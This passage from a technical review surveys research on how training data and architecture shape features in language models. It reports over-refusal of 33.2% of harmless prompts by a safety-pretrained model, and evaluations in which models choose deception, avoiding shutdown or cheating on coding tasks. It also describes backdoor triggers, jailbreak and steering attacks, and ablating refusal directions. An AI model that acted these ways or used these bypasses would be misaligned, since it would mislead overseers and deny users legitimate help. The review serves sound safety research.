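| The fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Early on, many of the important entries stood for particular words or fragments. Entries for whole grammatical classes became important later, some of them after accuracy had levelled off, so a test of behaviour would have missed this change. A few entries, like the one for "man", mattered early and late but hardly at all in between, and most of these were hard to interpret.

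In BLOOM 1B, which was trained on text in many languages, entries were often specific to one language early in training. Later, more of the important entries were shared by several languages, especially those in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer entries with the other languages, perhaps because their rules of agreement are more complex. All these effects are estimates from gradients, and people labelled the entries by hand, so the broad order is more reliable than any single row of the table.

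Directions for character traits also form early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so they gave it a description of a character named Alex and a situation, and let it continue the text. They used another model to select the coherent continuations that showed the trait. They then built steering vectors as differences of means, with the opposite character as the contrast.

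Vectors extracted within the first 0.22% of pre-training could already steer the model. The features may form even earlier, since the method needs a model that can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they still steered the finished assistant. Most of these results held for a second model, Apertus 8B, but its vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the assistant version.

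Both studies followed ordinary training runs, so they show when features appear but not which documents produce them. To find that out, researchers have to change the data and train again.

### Removing a subject

The most direct change is to leave text out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for models whose weights anyone can download. Such models are hard to protect with refusals, because users can fine-tune them away. To make the model more resistant to tampering, they filtered out text containing dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications. Someone who wants the knowledge back then has to teach it to the model. Resistance to tampering is a property of the model's behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from it which features the model lacks.

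Filtering can also target attitudes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in mid-training. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They used a list of blocked terms to remove 9.3% of the pre-training data and replaced it with repeats of other documents.

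They then asked the base models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of invented situations. Each question offered one aligned action, which respects the developers' intentions, and one misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, and the unfiltered model 45%. This could mean that the filtered model has no feature for a treacherous AI, or that it has one but seldom connects it with the assistant.

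Removing bad examples may also remove what a model needs to recognise them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added bad examples instead. They kept the amount of clean text constant for the small model Olmo-1B and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. The model became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose, and a moderate share also improved its general ability. This is one of the few studies of pre-training data that examined activations, comparing probes across all the model's attention heads and layers. The results suggest that a model needs some harmful text to form a clear feature for harm, which later training can then use.

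### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can keep the harmful documents but change what the model learns from them. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful passages to keep the facts but explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted a special warning tag into harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token position.

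Because the model learns to predict the tag along with the other tokens, the probability it assigns to the tag serves as a harm detector. A search procedure called SafeBeam uses this probability while the model writes. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the altered documents at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw the altered documents after 20% or 60% of training were the hardest to lead into harmful completions, and the one trained only on safe text was the easiest. With SafeBeam, introducing the documents at the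 start worked best.

The group also trained linear probes on activations from the first, middle and last layers to tell safe web text from harmful text. The earlier the altered documents were introduced in training, the better the probes separated the two kinds, and the tags made this effect much larger. This makes sense, since predicting the tag requires detecting whether a passage is harmful.

This is fairly direct evidence that a choice of data changed a representation, but it has two gaps. First, models that started earlier also saw more altered text. Sam and colleagues respond that more altered text did not consistently make models safer. That is a good answer for the safety scores, but it doesn't settle the question for the probes, whose accuracy did improve with earlier starts. Second, they did not ablate the probe's direction to test whether refusals depend on it.

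These methods can make a model too cautious. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that a model released by Maini and colleagues refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When Minder's team applied its own post-training to the base version of that model, the figure fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, and then act that way when a prompt gives them the role of an AI. Their method, alignment pretraining, adds training documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well. Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and stories, and often included the AI's reasons for rejecting the worse option. The documents made up about 1% of the data, or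 5 billion tokens in pre-training and 500 million in mid-training. The researchers trained another model with the same amount of text about AIs that chose badly.

The table shows how often each base model preferred the misaligned action. The group had written documents about the situations in the first set of questions, but not about those in the second.

| Pre-training data | Situations covered by documents | Other situations |
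|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model improved about as much on situations that its documents did not cover, so memorising the right answers does not fully explain the fall from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the model trained with good examples still had an advantage. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding bad examples had less effect, and after post-training the model trained with them did better than the unfiltered one.

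All the questions still had the same two-choice format, and the models were too weak for long tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a harder test. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025, and continued its training on 230,000 of the same documents (about 340 million tokens). They then trained it to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

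On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good examples still helped and the bad ones still hurt, though the differences were smaller. On tests closer to ordinary conversation, the models trained on the two kinds of document got similar results on most measures, and both did as well as or better than a model that had seen neither kind. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, all three models scored about the same on average.

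This seriously limits the result from Tice and colleagues but does not refute it. OpenAI added the documents only after pre-training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. But if documents about bad AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the model may be learning that the subject is important, or that it is probably in a test, rather than to behave like the AIs it reads about. Both studies measured behaviour, which can't separate these explanations. Researchers could make progress by taking the models that Tice and colleagues released and reading and ablating the features that represent being tested.

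### Explaining principles in mid-training

Training documents can also explain why a model should behave in a certain way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses such documents for mid-training, before ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. The documents are synthetic and discuss the model's specification, which is the developer's statement of how the model should behave.

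The group tested Qwen3-32B in situations where an agent could reach its goal by harmful means. The two stages together reduced misaligned actions from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning the model to reason about the specification, without the documents, reduced them to 14%, so training on the documents accounts for only part of the improvement. The same fine-tuning data also led to different behaviour depending on which specification the model had read about. A plausible explanation is that example conversations fit many possible rules, and the documents make one of them more likely. These percentages don't measure whether the model acquired a feature for that rule.

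Google DeepMind researchers tried a similar procedure on Gemini 3 Flash, starting from a short list of desirable traits. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the chat fine-tuning instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

The effect of training on documents alone can be fragile. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals, but the resulting advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The fine-tuning may have reversed a change that the documents made to a feature, or the changed feature may have remained while the model stopped acting on it. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing the hidden layers before and after fine-tuning.

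### Building a persona into the data

Minder and colleagues go further by adding text in the future assistant's voice to the pre-training data. A language model reads the first part of a web document and writes a short first-person reflection on it, citing a constitution (a written list of values) where it applies. The researchers insert the reflection where the model stopped reading, after a token that marks the change of speaker, and train the future assistant to predict both the document and the reflection.

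They added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. Half of the annotated text, measured in tokens, came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful and half from harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. To test the effect of timing, they trained another model with the same reflections, all placed in mid-training. Both models had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the persona's style.

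The model that saw reflections early followed the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas its training had not targeted, it chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw reflections late, and 18 points less often than the one that saw none. Late reflections were enough to produce resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

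The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the persona. Minder and colleagues use the term persona binding to mean that pre-training supplies a character and post-training has to attach the assistant to it. In one test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited such articles 21% as often as with the full set. A model without reflections never cited them, so the knowledge must have come from pre-training.

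They also ablated a direction in each model's residual stream that earlier research had found to control refusals. This made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. But the models with early reflections kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, so their better choices can't depend entirely on the refusal direction. The experiment doesn't locate the persona, which might be one feature, several, or a change in how later layers use features that every model has. Minder and colleagues published their checkpoints, so someone could look for it with the method that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for character traits.

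The evidence on timing is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, even though the late model was trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the late model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout. Late documents may be enough for situations that resemble the documents, while broader effects need longer exposure, which could reconcile this result with those from Minder and colleagues. OpenAI's results would fit that explanation, but nobody has compared early and late documents on realistic tasks in a large model.

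### What it costs to choose data in advance

Testing a choice of data usually means training another model. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, so they did not repeat runs with different random starting weights. This makes it hard to know how much two models would differ by chance. Smaller runs need less compute but can give misleading results. When Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the advantage of early reflections over late ones on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, compared with 19 at the larger scale.

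The developer also has to decide what to change before anyone has used the model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that a developer who picks a few control signals for pre-training and later needs others has to restart pre-training. They propose conditional pre-training on a large set of features, which lets developers make more of these choices later. Adding documents in mid-training is a compromise that needs less training, since a team can start from an existing base model and try several versions.

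Filters make mistakes, and they can remove useful knowledge along with the material they target. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check documents that their classifier had put in the most harmful class, and Claude agreed with the classifier in only about 3% of cases. Many of the other documents may still be harmful to a lesser degree, but a developer who deleted the whole class would lose text that a more careful reader would keep.

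How much filtering reduces a model's other abilities depends on the subject removed. Removing discussion of AI lowered the average score of Tice and colleagues' model on seven general benchmarks only from 0.49 to 0.48. Sam and colleagues' model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for their model that saw altered documents from the start. They attribute the general pattern to the quality of the rewritten text, and the two models' averages over all benchmarks were close, at 36.1% and 37.2%. Broad tests like these contain few questions about subjects closely related to the filtered one, such as ordinary virology when bioweapons are filtered, so they could easily miss a loss of knowledge in those subjects.

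Finally, filtering affects what a model can recall from training, but a prompt can still supply the missing information. If a user pastes in a document that was filtered out, or a search tool retrieves it, attention can carry its information to later positions, as with any other text. A model that has learned general biology might then be able to use the facts that the filter removed. A developer who offers the model through a website can check prompts and search results, but nobody can enforce such checks once people run the model on their own computers.

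## Designing pre-training so that a feature has a known place

Choosing the training documents changes what a model learns but doesn't control where in the network the features form. Researchers have to search for them afterwards, and may pick the wrong direction. Some methods avoid this search by changing the architecture, the loss or the gradients so that a feature forms in a place the developer knows beforehand. That place can be a single neuron, one number in the residual stream, a removable module or a separate input.

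### Pushing features into single neurons

An early attempt changed the nonlinear function in the MLP block. In 2022, Anthropic researchers replaced the usual function with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x lists the values that a layer's neurons receive. Softmax turns these values into fractions that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values, and each value is then multiplied by its own fraction. If four neurons receive 4, 1, 1 and 1, the fractions are about 0.87 for the first and 0.04 for each of the others, so the outputs are about 3.5 and 0.04. If all four receive 2, each fraction is 0.25 and each output is 0.5. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons comes out much weaker. This creates pressure during training to line features up with neurons.

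The researchers compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, the largest with 50 billion parameters. Evaluators examined 60 neurons from each model by reading text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which kind of model it came from. They quickly found a clear hypothesis for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons.

SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored the performance, but can also amplify the small activations that SoLU had suppressed. The researchers suspected that some features survived in those small activations, spread over many neurons and harder to find than before. Someone who studied only the readable neurons could miss these features and think they fully understood the layer.

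SoLU also doesn't let the developer choose which feature goes to which neuron. If, as Cammarata estimates, about 90% of the poles in an ordinary model have one main function, SoLU is also less useful than it seemed in 2022.

### Removing most of the connections

Even a neuron with a clear meaning is hard to trace if it has thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model does better if it doesn't spread a concept over more neurons than it needs.

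The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how compact the models' circuits were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pre-training loss, where nearly all weights are nonzero. Removing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

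The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The whole model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

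Some units in the harder circuits still served several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, unlike in the dense models it tested.

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

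They therefore tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two networks at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a string that opened with a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

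### Routing the gradients

Sparsity makes features easier to find, but the developer still can't choose where a particular one will be. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, makes that choice possible. The model processes every example as usual, but during the backward pass a mask m determines which parts can learn from it:

routed gradient = m · ∂L/∂h

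Suppose an activation h has three numbers and the gradient of the loss is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). With the mask (1, 0, 0), the routed gradient is (0.2, 0, 0), so the example changes only weights that affect the first number. The developer picks a mask for each kind of data, and a mask of all ones gives normal training.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and chose the first coordinate of its residual stream as the place for California. Wherever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradients to all the other coordinates in layers 6 to 18. They then compared the chosen coordinate with each token's vector in the unembedding matrix. "California" matched best, and the next matches included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not blocked gradients for any of these. Adding to the coordinate while the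 model ran made it write about California.

Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the spread to related data. Once the chosen place has a feature that helps with text about California, it also reduces the error on text about Sacramento. That leaves little error to make a second, similar feature grow elsewhere.

Absorption matters most when labels are incomplete. A data filter misses harmful documents that have no label, so the model learns from them. With gradient routing, some of that learning can go to the reserved place, which the developer can later delete. The group tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned trees or forests as unwanted. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than filtering did. The model also got worse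 at predicting other stories, and the damage grew as the group routed more text.

Their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, isolated the topic less well. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they briefly trained the model on web text to repair it and retrained it on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology papers and 0.03 higher on web text. The reserved neurons had therefore held more than virology, though the general abilities were easier to restore.

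### When labels are missing or wrong

Blocking the gradient at an activation has two drawbacks. It also changes the gradients for all the earlier weights that act through that activation, and it doesn't block updates to the matrix that writes the MLP block's output. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute all the gradients normally and then set those for the protected weights to zero. They reserve a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for the unwanted subject, and treat the training text in three ways:

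| Label | What runs | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | The whole model | Only the reserved weights |
| Other subjects | The model with its reserved weights at zero | Only the other weights |
| No label | The whole model | All weights |

To measure how much knowledge leaks outside the reserved weights, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was about 0.7% (965,000 / 144,000,000), while for a filter it would be 100% by definition. In models from 8 to 64 million parameters, leakage fell as size increased. When the researchers measured gradients without masking,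 Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, which supports the absorption explanation.

They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects contain some biology. Their method removed more of it than a strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, yet it kept more knowledge of those subjects. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5%. The biology was also harder to restore than with a standard method that removes knowledge after training. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore it, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 50 for the standard method.

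Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Each MLP block has a large core and a small extra module for each subject, and its output is

h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in)

where E_i is a module and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. A batch of virology text always updates the virology module, and in the main experiment it updates the core half the time. A higher share would make the model better at virology but leave more of it in the core. On some general batches, the researchers also switch on a random module, so that the core works well with or without it.

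One training run with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp gives 16 possible combinations of modules turned on or off. A developer who used filters would have to train a separate model for each combination. Raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 gradually restores the model's performance on that module's subject without affecting general performance.

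The researchers measure how much a model retains of a removed subject by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. When half the data had no labels, their model with 800 million parameters scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, so it had lost more. With complete labels, the modules roughly matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but so did a simpler method that trains a model on general text and then adds a small fine-tuned adapter for each subject. The modules did better than the adapters when labels were missing or several subjects were switched on at once.

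These later experiments locate whole subjects, and each subject must involve many features. The California experiment comes closer to giving a single feature a known place, but it covers only one concept in a fairly small model.

### Preference tags

A developer can also give a feature a known place in the model's input. In conditional pre-training, the model learns to predict text given a label that describes it, and whoever runs the model later can set the label.

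*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used just two labels. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training data, and the researchers put a "good" tag before segments that scored above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. When they used the model, they started its output with the "good" tag. This let the model learn from bad text without imitating it.

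They tried this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags. Of the five alternatives to ordinary training they compared, tagging gave the best balance between reducing toxicity and staying close to the output of GPT-3, a much more capable model. Filtering did slightly better than tagging at making code follow a style guide. Adding the tags only in a later fine-tuning stage reduced toxicity much less than adding them from the start.

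Two tags let a developer control only one thing. They are also in the same sequence as the rest of the text, so later text can outweigh them.

### Why a separate label helps

Castillo and colleagues address both problems with a pair of models called MANCELLE. Their argument starts from an equation for predicting the next token x_t from the text before it, x_<t, when the text could come from several sources f:

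p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f) · p(f | x_<t)

An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text, which is the second factor. Suppose the source is either Wikipedia or Reddit, and the word "lol" has a probability of 0.001 on Wikipedia and 0.05 on Reddit. If the text so far makes Wikipedia 90% likely, the model should give "lol" a probability of

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

A user then adds a few chatty sentences, which lower the probability of Wikipedia to 10%. The probability of "lol" rises to

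0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0451

If the model instead receives the label "Wikipedia" as an input, it predicts from p(x_t | x_<t, Wikipedia) alone. The second factor drops out, so the probability stays at 0.001 however chatty the text looks. In practice, the text still affects the prediction through the first factor, so the label limits the user's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

A model will learn to use the label only if it lowers the loss. The lowest average loss a model can reach on a segment Y after context C is the entropy H(Y | C), a measure of how unpredictable the segment is. With a label F it is H(Y | C, F), and the difference is

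H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

This difference is the information the label adds to the context. If the preceding text already makes the label obvious, the difference is zero and the model can ignore the label without predicting any worse.

### MANCELLE's control channel

The labels come from a sparse autoencoder trained on a different model, Gemma 3 4B. Many of its features are unclear or nearly identical, so the researchers reduced them in stages:

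| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 65,536 features |
| Drop features that are very rare, very common or unclear | 16,261 features |
| Merge near-synonyms | 4,304 clusters |
| Group related clusters | 1,714 clusters |
| Keep the clusters that best cover the training text | 844 units, covering 7,208 features |

A language model judged which features were clear. The researchers checked 150 of the features by hand and agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

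Each training document is cut into segments of about 256 tokens, and the units active in each segment are recorded. For each segment, the model receives a random number of units marked as present, usually about a dozen, and a similar number marked as absent. A separate encoder, as deep and wide as the main network, processes these marks. Each layer of the main network attends to the encoder's output, but the encoder receives no input from the main network.

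When the model generates text, nobody knows yet which units the next segment will contain. The model therefore also learns to predict them, and its loss has two parts:

L = L_text + 0.1 · L_units

L_units = −(1/M) Σ_i [b_i ln q_i + (1 − b_i) ln(1 − q_i)]

L_text is the usual next-token loss and M is the number of units. For unit i, b_i is 1 if the next segment contains it and 0 if not, and q_i is the model's predicted probability that it does. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum if the unit is present and 2.30 if it is absent. During generation, the model's own predictions become the signal for the next segment. To steer the model, the developer computes a target signal from examples of the concept or from a one-sentence description, and mixes it in.

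Ordinary documents stay on one subject, which makes the labels easy to guess. The researchers therefore cut documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations. If a passage about gardening continues with a segment about football, for example, the signal marks football as present and gardening as absent, and the model can't predict the change of subject without it.

### Steering and resistance to attack

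MANCELLE-3B has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens, mostly by repeating a set of 54 billion. The researchers compared it with three open models of similar size on 100 concepts from AxBench, using its scale of 0 to 2. They then attacked the steering in two ways. First, a language model wrote an instruction to suppress the concept and revised it up to eight times. Second, an optimiser added four input vectors that need not match any real token. The last two columns show how much of the concept score remained after these attacks, for 50 of the concepts.

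| Model | Steering method | Concept | Fluency | Left after written attack | Left after vector attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Control channel | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 81% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.22 | 76% | 88% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Prompt, after training on steered replies | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Prompt | 1.21 | 1.45 | 19% | 34% |

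The plain prompt seems robust on Pythia only because it had little effect in the first place, since replies without steering already score about 0.28. Adding a difference-of-means vector to Pythia raised the concept score to 1.11 but reduced fluency to 0.03.

The most informative comparison is with the version of Pythia trained further on 361,000 of MANCELLE's steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt. It expressed concepts more strongly than MANCELLE, even after the written attack (1.41 compared with 1.23). The comparison favours Pythia somewhat, because its prompts had the same form in training and testing. Even so, strong steering doesn't seem to require special pre-training. MANCELLE did better under harder attacks. After the vector attack, it scored 1.06 and Pythia scored 0.56. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning undid the steering for 2 of the 37 concepts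 successfully steered in MANCELLE, compared with 21 of 47 in Pythia.

The protection applies to the text input, not to the activations. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations removed up to 39% of MANCELLE's concept score while keeping at least 80% of its fluency, a reduction within the range for the other models. Anyone who can download the weights can do this subtraction.

The design also seems to make the model less capable. MANCELLE-3B scored 35% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39% for Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to the repeated data. But they also trained a 400-million-parameter version and an ordinary model of about the same size on the same documents. The 400-million-parameter version scored 21% and the ordinary model scored 30%, so repetition alone can't explain the loss.

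### Choice, cost and scale

| Method | Must the developer choose features in advance? | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | No, and the developer can't place a chosen one | Some features may become harder to find | 50 billion parameters |
| Weight sparsity | No, and the developer can't place a chosen one | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
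| Gradient routing with modules | Yes, by labelling some of the data | Up to 10% more active MLP weights and a more complex training system | 5 billion parameters |
| Preference tags | Yes | Scoring every segment | 124 million parameters |
| MANCELLE | Only a broad vocabulary | A second network, labelling and lower test scores | 3 billion parameters |

Gradient routing has the best evidence for isolating a few known subjects, and its overhead is modest. MANCELLE suits a developer who doesn't yet know what will need steering, because a new concept can be represented as a combination of existing units. Labelling took only 5 to 10% of MANCELLE's computing budget because the data were repeated. With fresh text throughout, labelling would take about half as much computation as pre-training.

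Little is known about how post-training affects these designs. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. MANCELLE's post-training used only demonstrations, and the researchers supplied the control signal throughout, so the model was never rewarded for ignoring that signal.

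## What ordinary post-training does to existing features

Developers post-train nearly every model they release to the public. Post-training might create a feature that the base model lacked, remove one it had, or leave one in place and change only when and how the model uses it. The difference matters because if a model has only stopped using a harmful feature, further fine-tuning or an unusual prompt could bring the feature back into use.

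Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary post-training reuses existing features. The evidence that it creates new ones is weaker, partly because the main method for finding new features can label old ones as new.

### Early evidence for reuse

In 2023, Jain and colleagues asked in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or modifies old ones. They used synthetic tasks, so they knew which abilities pre-training had taught, and then used probes and pruning to look for those abilities after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities. It usually added a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues called a wrapper. In many cases, they could get the model to use its old ability again by pruning a few weights or neurons.

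Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found something similar in Llama-7B on a task that required tracking which object was in which box. They compared the base model with one version fine-tuned on conversations and two fine-tuned on arithmetic. All four used largely the same circuit for the task, and the fine-tuned versions were more accurate mainly because they handled information about the correct object's position better.

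Preference training can also leave an unwanted feature almost unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. They had already located neurons whose output vectors promote toxic words. Training barely changed those vectors. Instead, it made small changes to many other weights, which together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. When the researchers scaled up the input weights of a few of these neurons, the model became toxic again.

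These studies covered small models, narrow tasks or both. Current post-training uses far more data and adds long periods of reinforcement learning, so later researchers had to check whether the pattern still holds.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so both models have the same layers and neurons in the same places. Researchers give both models the same text, because if each model wrote its own reply, the activations might differ only because the words differed. They then record both models' activations at the same layer and position.

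Researchers can compare a neuron's activations, the passages that activate it most and its output vector in the base and post-trained models. They can also train a probe on the base model's activations and test it on the post-trained model's. If this probe fails but one newly trained on the post-trained model works, the information is still there along a different direction. If both fail, the model may have lost the information or may now store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Researchers can also apply a word lens to both models at the same point in the text.

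Dictionaries are harder to carry over to a fine-tuned model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested autoencoders trained on two base models on fine-tuned versions of those models. Performance stayed reasonable for a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics but fell sharply for a Gemma-2b model fine-tuned on code. A poor fit could mean that the model has new features, or only that its activations have shifted.

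Other methods start from the overall difference between the models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) puts several of them into a common form. Each method subtracts one model from the other, extracts a few directions from the difference and turns each direction into a ranked list of words. The subtraction can use the weights or the average activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text. If fine-tuning has made a model bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top. *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the models' output scores. It measures how much fine-tuning raises each token's score in many contexts, then combines the results into one or more ranked lists. These lists can show what a model has learned to say, but not which internal features changed.

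A difference from the base model can also come from ordinary exposure to the training text. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied models with backdoors, and for each one they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger very high in a backdoored model, but ranked it just as high in the control. The method had detected that the model had learned to recognize the trigger, whether or not the trigger changed its answers. Researchers studying post-training need similar controls before they can attribute a changed feature to a particular behavior taught in training.

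### When a crosscoder reports an old feature as new

The crosscoders that tracked features through pre-training can also compare a base model with its post-trained version, again with one strength f_i per dictionary entry and a separate direction for each model. In the original design from 2024, training minimises

L = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_post − x̂_post‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^post‖)

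The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation, and the last is the sparsity penalty. After training, researchers compare the lengths of an entry's two directions:

R_i = ‖d_i^base‖ / (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^post‖)
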